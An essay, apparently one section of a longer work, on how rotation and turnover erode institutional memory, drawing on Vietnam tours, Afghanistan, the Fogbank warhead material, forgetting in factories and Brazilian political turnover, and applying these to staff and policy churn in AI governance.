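# Personnel rotation, policy churn and lost institutional memory in AI governance

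## The complaint about one-year tours in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, the United States Army sent soldiers to Vietnam for twelve-month tours. Officers also served a year, but many commanded troops for only about half of it. Critics inside the war effort objected that people left just as they had learned the job, so their successors had to learn it from the beginning. John Paul Vann, a former Army lieutenant colonel and one of the best known of these critics, said the United States had been in Vietnam not for nine years but "for one year nine times".

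People now raise a similar worry about efforts to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Much of that work takes years, but researchers leave companies, officials leave government, governments rename and move the institutes they founded, and companies and presidents rewrite or revoke policies. It is an open question whether this turnover does the kind of damage Vann had in mind. Vietnam is a good place to start because the Army answered the complaint in some detail and Pentagon analysts tried to quantify part of it.

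Rotation is the planned replacement of people after a fixed period, whatever their performance. Turnover is the share of an organisation's staff who leave in a year for any reason, so it can be high without any rotation. Policy churn is the repeated replacement, reversal or rewriting of policies before anyone can judge their effects. Institutional memory is the past experience an organisation can still use, held in people, records, routines and tools. An army that sends home everyone who knew a district may still have the maps and files, and it will certainly still have its habits, which were part of the problem in Vietnam.

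### The remark and its variants

Sources differ on the number in Vann's remark. HistoryNet's article on the rotation policy, which Mark DePue wrote for *Vietnam Magazine* in 2006, gives nine. *Army Unit Cohesion in Vietnam* (Kaplan, 1987) has "one year ten times". The earliest traceable printing is in a RAND Corporation study, *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* (Komer, 1972), which quotes Vann as saying, "We have one year's experience twelve times over." None of the three gives an occasion or a date. Robert Komer had run the American pacification programme, the attempt to secure the countryside and win over its population, and Vann had served in it, so Komer may have heard him say it.

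Komer's version also states the complaint better, because it is about why experience failed to accumulate, while the later ones are about how long the country had been at war. On the same page, Komer quotes the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who described an American operation that "will never grow tired, but also will never grow wiser". Huntington is fairer than Vann because he acknowledges that the system had a benefit, since fresh people have energy.

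### How the tours worked

The twelve-month tour predated the large-scale American war in Vietnam. According to Komer, it followed a peacetime custom of thirteen-month tours in places where soldiers could not bring their families. In October 1961 the Office of the Secretary of Defense apparently tried to lengthen the tours of unaccompanied military advisers in Vietnam from twelve months to eighteen. The Army objected that this would be unfair to the men, and won.

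By 1965, when ground troops arrived in large numbers, the law left little room for tours longer than a year. A draftee owed the Army two years. Basic and specialist training took four to six months of that, transport took another month or two, and he earned a month of leave for each year. HistoryNet calculates that this left little more than a year for service overseas. President Lyndon Johnson had also refused to call up the reserves and the National Guard, because he feared that a debate in Congress about the war would sink his domestic programme. Without them the Army had too few units to exchange whole battalions between Vietnam and home, so it kept the battalions in Vietnam and replaced their soldiers individually.

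Stanley Resor, the Secretary of the Army, proposed a fifteen-month tour, which he estimated would cut the number of replacements needed in Vietnam by 20 percent. His arithmetic was right, since a force that replaces one-fifteenth of its people each month needs a fifth fewer newcomers than one that replaces a twelfth. The Army's chief of staff and the other services opposed him because they feared that longer tours would hurt morale, enlistment and health in a hard climate. The tour stayed at twelve months for nearly everybody, except for about 130 senior officers who got nineteen-month tours.

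What does a twelve-month tour do to the experience of a force? Suppose that the force has a constant size, that everyone serves exactly twelve months, and that arrivals are spread evenly over the year. Each month one-twelfth of the force goes home and as many newcomers arrive. On any given day, then, there are as many people in their first month as in their second, their third and so on up to their twelfth. Time in country is uniformly distributed between zero and twelve months, and its average is

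(1/12) × ∫₀¹² t dt = (1/12) × (12²/2) = 6 months.

With staggered one-year tours, a quarter of the force has been in Vietnam for less than three months and nobody has been there for more than twelve. Once the staggering is complete, average experience stays at six months, whether the force is in its second year or its seventh. Had everyone stayed, the average would have risen by a month every month. The real average differed somewhat from six months because deaths and wounds cut some tours short and some men volunteered for second or third tours, though Komer treats those who returned as exceptions. At the peak of almost 550,000 American troops, the one-year rule implied about 46,000 replacements a month, or an annual turnover of 100 percent.

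A battalion that sailed to Vietnam together would have lost nearly all its people in the same month a year later. To prevent this, personnel officers staggered return dates by moving soldiers between units. The BDM Corporation's *A Study of Strategic Lessons Learned in Vietnam* (1980), written for the Army, concluded that these transfers often destroyed the units' cohesion.

The six-month command was a separate and more puzzling decision. In peacetime the Army required officers to command a battalion (several hundred soldiers) for at least eighteen months and a company (one of the units that make up a battalion) for at least a year. In Vietnam it let field commanders decide. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints the Pentagon's count of how long officers held these commands. Of 118 battalion commanders who left for reasons other than death, injury,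 illness or dismissal, 69 had commanded for less than six months. Of 243 company commanders, 123 had commanded for less than four. If a post changes hands every six months, its commander has on average been in the job for three months.

General William Westmoreland, who commanded the American forces in Vietnam, chose the six-month command in 1965, though no draft law required it. He did so partly because he expected the war to be short and partly because he wanted as many officers as possible to have led troops in combat in case of a war with the Soviet Union. Commanding an American unit in battle was the best thing an ambitious officer could have on his record, and Komer explains that so many officers wanted to do it that the Army limited most commands to six months to give more of them a turn. Advising the South Vietnamese army did much less for a career. Komer writes that after 1965 the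 advisory effort tended to get less qualified men, and to lose them as soon as they became experienced.

HistoryNet describes how James McDonough, a new lieutenant, took over a platoon near the village of Truong Lam in 1970. He found his predecessor lying on his stomach in a hollow in the ground and spent most of a night talking to him there. The man had spent his six months avoiding combat and explained that he had a family to think of. By this account, McDonough led the platoon well, but six months later he left too, and his men got another lieutenant who had never been in battle.

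Writers on the subject tend to treat two complaints about short tours as one. The first is that knowledge leaves with the person. The second, which even perfect handover notes would not solve, is that a person who will be gone in six months has little reason to fix anything that takes longer. BDM Corporation blamed short tours for this second problem as well, writing that some commanders seemed to believe weak training and leadership in their units were for their successors to fix.

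### The evidence of harm

Brian Jenkins served in Vietnam as a Special Forces captain and then in a planning group at the American headquarters in Saigon. In July 1969, just back from his third trip, he gave a talk that RAND later printed as *The Unchangeable War* (Jenkins, 1970). In it he compared the Army in Vietnam to "a recording tape that is erased every twelve months" and argued that the one-year tour condemned it to learn the same lessons over and over. The tour's defenders called it the most important support of morale. Jenkins did not deny that it helped morale, but he questioned the value of that morale and suggested that the war might be producing "high-morale losers and low-morale winners".

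It's a good line, but it is a personal assessment, as its preface acknowledges. Jenkins named nine obstacles to change, and the lack of an organisational memory was the eighth. The earlier ones included the Army's conviction that it was already winning by its own measures, the belief that any failure called for more troops, and a promotion system that rewarded officers for enemy dead. Most of these would have survived a longer tour. They are also, in a sense, the opposite of forgetting, because the Army had trained, organised and equipped itself for a conventional war in Europe and kept that doctrine even as all its people in Vietnam were replaced year after year. The schools, manuals and promotion boards that carried the doctrine were at home, unaffected by the one-year tours, so only what people learned in Vietnam itself depended on those who rotated.

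Komer wrote of a "shocking lack of institutional memory", which he blamed largely on short tours. He thought the damage was worst in intelligence and advising, both of which depend on knowing particular people and places. He also quoted two former Pentagon officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who observed that staff officers and field commanders usually held more than one job within their single year and so had little time to absorb any lessons.

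Yet Komer's chapter contains a case that rotation cannot explain. The British had fought a successful campaign against guerrillas in Malaya and the French had lost a war in Vietnam, but the Americans made little use of either experience. When an American Army historian visited the French military attaché in Saigon in 1963, he learned that no other American had done so. The knowledge was available in the city, but people did not think they needed it. Komer had also been one of the senior officials whose performance he was explaining, and he warned his readers that he could hardly escape a somewhat parochial view. His study, like Jenkins's talk, is informed testimony, and neither man compared units that kept their people with units that did not.

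The Pentagon's Systems Analysis office came closer in January 1968, when its monthly report on the war carried an article on whether units lost fewer men once their commanders had been in the job for a while. The data, which Thayer reprints, covered Army combat battalions in Vietnam in 1965 and 1966, with 102 rifle companies. To focus on deaths that a commander's decisions could plausibly affect, the analysts concentrated on "sizeable skirmishes", days on which a single company lost five or more men. They also counted any deaths on those days in the other rifle companies of its battalion. Smaller losses, caused mostly by snipers, mines and booby traps, were as high under experienced battalion commanders as under new ones.

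In sizeable skirmishes, battalions lost 2.46 men per month under commanders with less than six months in post, and about 1.6, or two-thirds as many, under commanders with more. The analysts checked whether this was because the Army left its better officers in command for longer. Death rates under the long-serving commanders during their first six months were about the same as under those who left early, so the long-serving group had not started out better.

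Company commanders showed a weaker pattern, which the analysts thought might be caused by inexperienced battalion commanders. A company commander's own risk of being killed or seriously wounded rose during each of his first four months, then fell in the fifth to about a third of its fourth-month level and stayed there. He could have served six more months after the fourth at less total risk than he had already faced, but half of company commanders moved to other jobs at about the time the risk fell.

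The Army's operations staff replied at once that the article counted losses and ignored what the fighting achieved. In the Ia Drang valley in 1965, no American battalion commander had been in combat for longer than three months and losses were high, yet the Army regarded the battle as a major victory. The staff added that nearly everyone was new in 1965, from privates to generals, so the data could not separate a commander's inexperience from his unit's. They also argued that commanders burn out and grow cautious after half a year, so they may lose fewer soldiers because they are no longer fighting as hard. The headquarters in Saigon issued its own rebuttal in March, complaining that the analysts had assumed combat to be equally intense for both groups and that the months of command were inconsistent between tables.

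The analysts answered some of these objections. They dropped the 1965 data and reached the same conclusion from 1966 alone. They explained that the tables disagreed because one included some later data. They could say only that differences in intensity ought to even out over so many units and places. They had no data on enemy losses or burn-out, so the burn-out objection remains unanswered. The figures show that battalions under experienced commanders lost fewer men in big fights, but not that they fought better.

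The two-thirds figure is also less certain than it sounds, because it compares 434 months of command by newer commanders with only 50 by experienced ones. At 1.6 deaths a month, those 50 months yield about 80 deaths. The measure counts only deaths that came in groups of at least five, so these came from sixteen engagements at most. One or two more engagements with heavy losses would have closed much of the gap. The experienced group was so small because the Army moved nearly everyone out before they could join it.

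The Pentagon figures are about how long a commander held his command, so they don't test the twelve-month tour. Nobody in this literature measured whether units and headquarters kept making mistakes that their predecessors had learned to avoid, which was Vann's complaint.

### The dissent

Roger Kaplan, an artillery major who had taught history at West Point, argued in the journal of the Army War College that the one-year tour had received, in the words of his subtitle, "a bum rap". He was answering a slightly different charge from Vann's. Writers such as Richard Gabriel and Paul Savage, two former officers, had claimed that individual rotation dissolved the loyalties that hold a unit together and so helped to wreck the Army in the last years of the war. Kaplan pointed out that none of these critics had supported the claim with data, or even compared the American soldiers of 1968 with those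 of 1970.

Kaplan's case rests mainly on when the trouble occurred. The twelve-month rule was in force throughout the war, but the drug use, indiscipline and refusals came mainly at the end, when combat and casualties were falling, so the rule alone does not explain them. Drawing mostly on veterans' memoirs, Kaplan argued that soldiers bind themselves to a unit when they need it to stay alive. In the field they depended on it for food, ammunition and rescue, and they taught newcomers quickly because a newcomer's mistakes could kill them. In the large, well-guarded bases, where most of the trouble occurred, soldiers did not need their unit to survive.

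Kaplan also questioned the critics' comparison with the Second World War. Soldiers in that war served for the duration, but heavy losses left their units with little continuity. Infantry units in Europe lost as many men as their full authorised strength every 85 to 100 days of combat. After 180 days, the infantry battalions of the US Fifth Army in Italy had fewer than 18 percent of their original soldiers left, most of them cooks, clerks and other support staff. Postwar researchers estimated that front-line soldiers burned out after about 180 days of combat. The Army recorded 927,307 cases of battle fatigue and discharged 320,000 of those men, which exceeded the number who died in combat (292,131). Compared with that record, a fixed date for going home looks humane. Kaplan credited the one-year tour with substantially lower psychiatric casualty rates than in the earlier war, and noted that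 even its critics conceded this.

The tour's contribution to the improvement is hard to separate from the effects of the nature of the war and of better medical and psychiatric care, both of which BDM Corporation discusses among the causes. BDM also disagrees with Kaplan about units. It found that those that had trained and deployed together generally performed far better than those the Army had filled with individuals. In 1968, according to HistoryNet, prominent military psychiatrists were warning that individual replacement was doing catastrophic damage to cohesion. Kaplan admitted that no authoritative research existed. His article shows that the charge about cohesion was unproven, but does not refute it.

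His defence of the one-year tour is the most careful one, but he agreed with the critics about six-month commands. He cited the Pentagon's two-thirds figure as evidence that short command tours raised casualties, and those casualties added to the turnover. Enlisted men who had to serve twelve months saw their officers leave after six and concluded that they alone were expendable.

Kaplan said almost nothing about institutional memory. He quoted Vann's remark, but responded to an argument about morale and loyalty. A loyal platoon can still walk into an ambush on a trail where its predecessors were ambushed the year before. His best evidence on memory was that respected combat commanders did not mention rotation as a problem when they wrote down their lessons. This evidence is weak because those commanders had served short tours themselves and would not have been around to see their lessons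 forgotten. Kaplan's case does show that a longer tour would have been harder on the people who served it.

### The same complaint in Afghanistan

HistoryNet and Kaplan conclude that the Army had little choice about rotating individuals, given the draft law and the President's refusal to mobilise the reserves. Those constraints do not seem to fully explain the problem, because the same complaint arose in Afghanistan, where the United States fought with an all-volunteer force after the draft had ended.

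In August 2021, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the American watchdog for the rebuilding effort, published *What We Need to Learn* (2021), its review of twenty years of that work. *'Strategic confusion' in Afghanistan* (Waller, 2021), a hostile commentary on the war effort, highlighted the phrase that newspapers kept repeating: the agencies had undergone "annual lobotomies" as their staff rotated. John Sopko, who headed SIGAR, applied it to the training of the Afghan army in particular. *Why 20 years wasn't enough to train the Afghan army to win* (Army Times, 2023) reported that American trainers seldom gave their successors a thorough handover. The newcomers often had little idea what the last team had taught, and taught the same small-arms tactics again.

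The Afghan case adds to the Vietnam story because rotation held back the other party, the Afghan soldiers, who did not rotate. They kept repeating the beginners' course and stayed at a junior level, while American troops took over the harder missions, partly because the Afghans were not ready for them. A partner who stays may well remember more than the organisation that keeps sending new people, but does not decide what the training covers.

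This too is a judgement in hindsight. The war in Afghanistan went badly for many other reasons, and the metaphor doesn't measure how much short tours contributed. Still, their return in Afghanistan counts against the idea that Vietnam's tours were an accident of one draft law. Short, predictable tours in a hard place appeal to the people who go and to the officials who must find them.

### Who does the corresponding work on AI

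Work on AI risk is split among many organizations with no common commander. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. They test their own models and publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which capabilities in a model trigger which safeguards. Governments have institutes that test models too. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed CAISSI in 2026. The British one is the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. Legislators write statutes, and American presidents issue executive orders, which are directives to federal agencies that a later president can revoke with a signature.

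The first difference from Vietnam is why and when people leave. The Army sent soldiers home on a known date. Most people who leave an AI company or institute do so by choice, at no fixed time, although short government contracts for AI specialists are closer to a tour. Suppose a random twelfth of an organisation's staff resigns each month and is replaced. Its annual turnover is 100 percent, the same as the Army's in Vietnam, but some people happen to stay for a long time. Once the pattern has settled, the average time in post is about twelve months, compared with six under one-year tours, and roughly one person in twenty has been there for more than three years. For any given level of turnover, a fixed term produces the lowest average experience because nobody stays beyond it. Vietnam was therefore close to a worst case, and the same turnover figure at an AI company would usually mean that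 staff had been in post longer.

Rotation removed good and bad officers alike, but resignations are not random. The people with the best offers elsewhere may go first, or those who disagree most with the management, and an organisation can lose a whole team in a month with nobody lined up to take over. It can also lose people it is better off without. The average doesn't show which of these has happened, so the particular departures have to be examined.

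The two cases also differ in how useful a person's knowledge is after they leave. An intelligence officer who knew the officials and trails of one Vietnamese district had little use for that knowledge at a base in Germany. A researcher who knows how to test a model for dangerous capabilities can take much of that skill from a company to a government institute or a rival, so the field may keep it even though the employer loses it. Some knowledge doesn't transfer, such as the history of a particular model or what colleagues tried and dropped, and confidentiality agreements can prevent the researcher from sharing more.

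The last difference is that in AI governance the rules also change, sometimes within months of their adoption. Jenkins complained that the doctrine in Vietnam stayed the same even though the people were new each year. A newcomer to an AI institute may find that both the policy and the colleague who could explain it are gone, whereas someone joining an American battalion in 1969 could at least rely on the manual.

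## How organisations lose knowledge when people leave

How much an organisation loses through turnover depends on where it kept its knowledge. A manual can last for decades, whether or not it is correct, but what an experienced colleague knows leaves with her unless somebody else has learned it. Researchers have studied such losses mostly in factories, where they can measure output.

### Where organisations keep what they know

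In their influential *Organizational Memory* (1991), the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson named five places inside an organisation that hold information about its past: individual people, the shared culture, work procedures, the structure of roles, and the physical workplace. They added outside archives, such as a regulator's files. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough*, written for managers, more plainly lists people and their working relationships, files and databases, work processes, and products. The four headings of people, records, routines and tools are enough for most purposes.

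When someone resigns, the organisation keeps its files, meetings and software, but these depend on people more than they appear to. If the most experienced member of a team that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities leaves, her colleagues still have the results of every test she ran. They may not know which results she distrusted, or that she gave up on an obvious improvement two years ago because it produced false alarms. Her software will run until a change elsewhere breaks it, and then someone has to work out what she meant by it. Much of what she knew is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people have not written down and often cannot fully write down. And if engineers at an AI company used to call her when a model behaved oddly, her successor takes over her phone number but has to earn the engineers' trust before they will call.

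Easterby-Smith and Lyles, who study organisational learning, describe how teams can lose abilities that they only had collectively, and how organisations can forget why they set up a particular routine. Forgetting the reason is a particular danger in safety work. Staff may keep running a check for years when nobody can justify it, until a manager in a hurry asks what it is for, gets no good answer and drops it.

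Organisations can lose knowledge even when nobody leaves. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) also lists reorganisation, new executives, tension with investors, and complacency after a long period without serious errors as causes. In it, Francisco Polidoro warned that such a period is no reason to care less about safety. Complacency is hard to avoid because a team that prevents accidents also removes the reminders of why it exists. The effect of departures is hard to study because they often coincide with a new boss and a reorganisation, and people may then blame the departures for all the lost knowledge.

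### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried on the US Navy's Trident missiles. The United States made the material in the 1980s and later closed the plant. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, set out to refurbish the W76, it needed Fogbank again and no longer knew how to make it. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the standard source, is an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency. It explains that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff with expertise in it had retired or left.

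All four kinds of memory had failed here. The experts had gone, the records were thin, and without a plant there were no tools and no production routine. Any one of the four kinds might have been enough. Good records would have helped new staff, and if a plant had kept making small batches, each generation of workers would have learned on the job.

After the audit, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead, published *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009). It describes how workers at the new plant followed the old process as closely as they could, but the product still had faults, which scientists eventually traced to the raw material. In the 1980s the material had contained an impurity that the process needed, and a modern cleaning step removed it. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered.

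This makes Fogbank an odder case of tacit knowledge than people usually assume. Workers can at least show an apprentice a skill they cannot describe. But nobody knew about part of what made the Fogbank process work, so even careful exit interviews with every retiring worker would have missed it. It was preserved only as long as the routine stayed the same. An AI evaluation that works for reasons its designers never noticed could likewise stop working if their successors tidy it up.

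Sources disagree about how much of the damage was due to lost knowledge. GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million and the delay at a year or more, but it blamed NNSA for mismanaging a risk it had foreseen. NNSA's plan had allowed time to relearn the process before full production, and GAO thought that following it might have avoided the overrun. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, concluded that the programme had been "terribly mismanaged" and that the audit did not show a lack of technical expertise. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late, which the Arms Control Association blamed on an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety procedures and poor oversight.

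Both groups had a stake in this reading. Fogbank had become an argument for building new weapons facilities, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suspected that Senator Jon Kyl would use it that way. NNSA had its own reasons to play the matter down. In answers that the Center published, the agency described the trouble as normal for any new production line, though it conceded that retirements had further complicated the work. Lost knowledge and bad planning can both explain the delay. NNSA had to relearn the process because the knowledge was gone, and the relearning made the warheads late because the agency had planned badly. An organisation can budget for this kind of relearning if it knows which knowledge it has lost.

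NNSA recovered the ability to make Fogbank with help from other nuclear sites and private industry, and said the new material was at least as good as the original. Its scientists also came to understand something about the material that its first makers had not. But NNSA had samples of the old material to compare with the new, a test that could detect failure, and a government willing to pay for another attempt.

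### How fast knowledge fades

Fogbank was a severe loss after production had stopped altogether. Economists have also tried to measure the gradual kind, in factories that were still working. They call it knowledge depreciation, the rate at which an organisation's useful experience disappears or goes out of date. The usual model is

Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + Eₜ

where Kₜ is the stock of knowledge in month t, Eₜ is the experience gained in that month (usually the number of ships or aircraft built), and λ is the fraction of last month's knowledge that the organisation retains. If λ is 1, nothing is lost, and K is simply everything the factory has ever built. A second equation links knowledge to productivity, normally by assuming that each doubling of K cuts the labour needed per unit by a fixed percentage.

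Economists can't observe λ directly, so they choose the value at which K best predicts the labour hours the factory actually used. If recent production predicts those hours better than older production does, their estimate of λ is below 1.

The classic data come from the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built by the thousand during the Second World War. The yards used one basic design, so researchers could track hours per ship from month to month. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found that the yards retained only about 75 percent of their knowledge from one month to the next. *Learning and Forgetting* (C. Lanier Benkard, 2000) found that Lockheed lost knowledge more slowly when building the L-1011, a wide-bodied airliner. It lost about 39 percent a year, so it kept roughly 96 percent from month to month.

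The gap between the two estimates is larger than it looks from the monthly figures. Suppose each doubling of knowledge reduces the labour needed by 20 percent, and a factory stops work for a year and then restarts.

| Knowledge kept each month | Left after a year's stop | Level at which the stock settles under steady production | Labour per unit after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (Argote and colleagues) | 3% | 4 months' output | about 3 times as much |
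| 96% (Benkard) | 61% | 25 months' output | 17% more |
| 100% (no forgetting) | 100% | it never settles | the same |

The third column follows from the model. When production is steady, the stock stops growing once monthly losses equal monthly gains, at K = E/(1 − λ). With 75 percent monthly retention, a yard reaches practically all of this level within its first year, so it has about as much knowledge in its fourth year as in its second. Average experience under the twelve-month tour likewise stayed at six months, however long the war went on.

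Later work cast doubt on the shipyard figure. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary sources from the National Archives and found rates of forgetting that were much smaller and "may well be zero". He controlled for changes in what the yards were building, because a yard that switches to an unfamiliar type of ship becomes less productive for a while even if everybody remembers everything. His earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), had raised doubts about the learning half of the model. The estimated rates of learning changed once he included data on the yards' investment in equipment, and some of the gain in productivity had come through lower ship quality.

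The Lockheed result has also been challenged. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. They found that costs on both the L-1011 and McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 rose slightly just before and after a strike, then quickly returned to normal. They also built a model of MD-80 production that included strikes, shortages of parts, and grounded aircraft, for which airlines might demand parts from unfinished planes. The model tracked actual costs closely without including organisational forgetting, even in a period when costs rose along with output. They had no data on parts shortages at Lockheed and used a proxy, but the role of forgetting shrank there too.

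The strikes are weaker evidence about turnover than they look, because supervisors and managers filled in on the production line and the workers later came back. The strikes show that a factory can briefly lose its workforce without much harm if the people who understand the process stay, but they don't show what happens when those people resign.

A more basic problem with using any of these numbers to measure the effect of departures is that λ combines every way of losing knowledge. People leave, but those who stay also get rusty, and old experience becomes useless when the product changes. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* separates two of these causes using data on ambulance companies and their workers. It finds that the companies lost knowledge, and that turnover accounted for twice as much of the effect as the decay of skills among those who stayed. This is better evidence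 than anything from the shipyards that organisations lose knowledge when people leave, though ambulance crews are very different from research teams.

These studies all rely on repeated work. Shipyards and ambulance companies do similar jobs many times, so researchers can see whether they get better or worse at them. A group that writes one safety framework a year does not produce enough similar work for that comparison, so it would be a mistake to apply the 75 or 96 percent figure to an AI institute. The model's logic still applies. An organisation that keeps losing a constant fraction of its knowledge will eventually reach a ceiling, where more years of work add nothing to what it knows, and it can raise that ceiling by losing less or learning faster.

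Argote and colleagues also found that shipyards that began production later were more productive from the start, apparently because they could draw on what earlier yards had learned. Once a yard was running, it no longer seemed to benefit from other yards' experience. If AI organisations are similar, a new institute may gain a great deal from people who have worked at an older one, while established organisations may keep relearning each other's lessons.

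### What turnover and growth do to experience

Some of the effects of departures need no estimate, only arithmetic. Suppose that 30 percent of an organisation's staff leave each year, that everyone is equally likely to go, and that the organisation replaces them all. Of the people who were there at the start, 70 percent remain after one year, 49 percent after two and 34 percent after three. After four years the share is

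0.7⁴ = 0.24, or 24 percent.

In many workplaces, recent hires are more likely to leave than long-serving staff, in which case more of the original staff would remain. The figure is still a reasonable starting point.

Whether knowledge survives depends on how many people had it. If only one person knew why the team had rejected a certain test, there is a 24 percent chance that she is still there after four years. If two people knew, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.76², or 42 percent. It takes nine people to raise it above 90 percent. A working relationship between two particular people lasts only if both stay, and the chance of that is 0.24², or about 6 percent. These figures assume that people leave independently, so sharing knowledge among nine members of a team gives little protection if the whole team resigns together.

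Growth lowers the average level of experience even if nobody leaves. Let an organisation start the year with N people. A share q of them leave, and headcount grows by a fraction g, so that at the end of the year N(1 − q) of the original people work there in a staff of N(1 + g). The share with more than a year's experience is

(1 − q)/(1 + g).

If an organisation doubles its headcount in a year with 20 percent turnover, only 40 percent of its staff (0.8/2) will have been there for more than a year. At a constant headcount, turnover would have to reach 60 percent to have the same effect. If the organisation doubles again the next year with the same turnover, only 16 percent of its staff will have been there for more than two years. Even with no departures, doubling leaves half the staff in their first year.

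A company with few resignations can still be full of people who do not know why it does things the way it does, if it has grown quickly. This dilution is easier to repair than the loss of experienced people. Suppose two companies each start with 100 people. One doubles in size while 20 of them leave, so it has 80 experienced people and 120 newcomers. The other stays the same size but replaces 60, so it has 40 and 60. Both have one and a half newcomers for each experienced person to teach, but the growing company has lost 20 people and the other has lost 60, along with whatever only they knew. In the growing company, somebody probably still has the answer a newcomer needs, and the newcomer has to find that person and get some of her time.

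The formula counts only time spent in the organisation, so a new hire with ten years' experience elsewhere counts as a beginner. That is accurate for knowledge of the organisation's own past, but it underestimates nearly everything else the new hire knows.

### When turnover adds knowledge

Departures may not always be a loss, because some of what an organisation remembers is wrong or out of date. James March, an organisation theorist at Stanford, studied this in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), using a simple computer simulation in which turnover can make an organisation more knowledgeable.

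In the simulation, reality is a list of thirty independent items, each with the value +1 or −1. Fifty people work in the organisation, and on each item a person believes +1, believes −1 or has no opinion. The organisation also has a "code", which stands for its official rules and beliefs and starts out blank. In every period two things happen:

- People learn from the code. Where it has a view that differs from theirs, they adopt it with a fixed probability.
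- The code learns from people, but only from those whose beliefs match reality on more items than its own. It moves towards the majority view in that group, and is more likely to move the larger the majority.

If nobody ever leaves, everyone ends up agreeing with the organisation's code and learning stops, even where the code is wrong. People who conform quickly make this worse, because someone who is right about an unpopular item gives up the belief before it can enter the code. An organisation whose members adopt the code slowly ends up better informed.

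March then added turnover. In each period, every member has some chance of leaving and being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace. Yet moderate turnover makes the code more accurate when members conform quickly, because newcomers bring back beliefs that everyone else had abandoned, and a few of those beliefs are correct. Turnover only does harm when members conform slowly, because they already disagree enough.

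The case for turnover is strongest when reality changes. Suppose that each item has a 2 percent chance of flipping in any period, and that everyone in the organisation already agrees with its code, so beliefs no longer change. Even if the code was perfect at first, each belief will be right with probability ½ + ½ × 0.96ᵗ after t periods. That is 75 percent after 17 periods and 56 percent after 50, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. In March's simulation, an organisation without turnover declines in this way because nobody is left who disagrees with the code. An organisation with a small, steady flow of newcomers keeps learning and stays well above chance.

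March's point about a changing reality certainly applies to AI, where progress is so fast that an evaluator's favourite test can become useless when a new model passes it easily. His assumption that newcomers have random beliefs is, if anything, too pessimistic. Someone who joins a government institute from an AI company already has informed beliefs, and may well know more about current models than the person she replaces.

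Other assumptions fit badly. One is that the organisation can always identify the people who understand reality better than its code does. A shipyard comes close, since it can count hours per ship. An organisation trying to prevent a rare disaster mostly doesn't find out who was right, and may end up learning from whoever is most senior or most confident. I expect the model's results depend on this assumption more than on any other, and AI governance comes nowhere near meeting it.

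March's model also makes knowledge easy to pass on. People learn an item by copying it, so there is no case like Fogbank, no apprenticeship and no relationship to rebuild. Hiring and training cost nothing, and those who leave are a random selection of the staff. Most importantly, turnover does little harm in the simulation because the organisation never loses the rules stored in its code. In AI governance, policy churn can remove the rules as well as the people.

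*Organizational learning with forgetting*, a later paper, complicates the argument about conformity by simulating people who can also forget what they have learned. When they do, faster learning from one another often makes beliefs within the organisation more varied, and slower learning is no longer always better. One plausible reason is that a belief held by only one person disappears when that person forgets it, so spreading it to colleagues helps preserve it. If so, teaching newcomers quickly need not stifle their ideas, and an organisation may not have to rely on outsiders for new ones.

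The Army in Vietnam had more turnover than March would have recommended, but it kept its doctrine because the newcomers had trained in the same schools and brought few differing views.

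## What turnover does to the performance of public agencies

Few government offices produce results that are easy to count. People also often leave an office because it is doing badly, so a link between departures and poor results does not show which caused which. The most convincing study addresses both problems by using school test scores to measure performance and close elections to separate cause from effect.

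### A new party in a Brazilian town hall

Town governments in Brazil run some local schools, and a new mayor can replace headmasters and teachers as well as senior officials. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) examined what happened to pupils when a different party took over.

The economists compared towns where the mayor's party only just won with towns where it only just lost. Comparing all towns would be misleading, because voters are more likely to throw out a mayor when something is going wrong, and that problem may also lower test scores. In the close elections, a few votes could have reversed the result, so chance largely determined which towns got a new party. The two groups should therefore have been alike, on average, in income, school quality and everything else that came before the election. If their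 test scores differ sharply afterwards, the change of party is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

The reasoning fails if mayors can fix close results, which would produce unusually many narrow wins and few narrow losses. Akhtari and colleagues tested for this in their appendix and found no sign of it. The estimated jump in the number of towns at the dividing line was 0.2 percent, but the standard error was about 6 percent, so the test could have missed a small amount of cheating.

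*Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, an earlier working paper by the same economists, found that the share of new municipal employees was 11 percentage points higher where a new party had taken office, and that the hiring happened within a few months. Some of the hires were additions rather than replacements, because the new mayors also enlarged the workforce. In the schools that the mayor controlled, Akhtari and colleagues found a sharp rise in the replacement of headmasters and teachers. Test scores there were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower than in towns that kept the same party, enough to move a median pupil to about the 47th or 48th percentile. That is a small loss for one child, but it lowered the average across a town's municipal schools, even though many of their teachers had presumably stayed.

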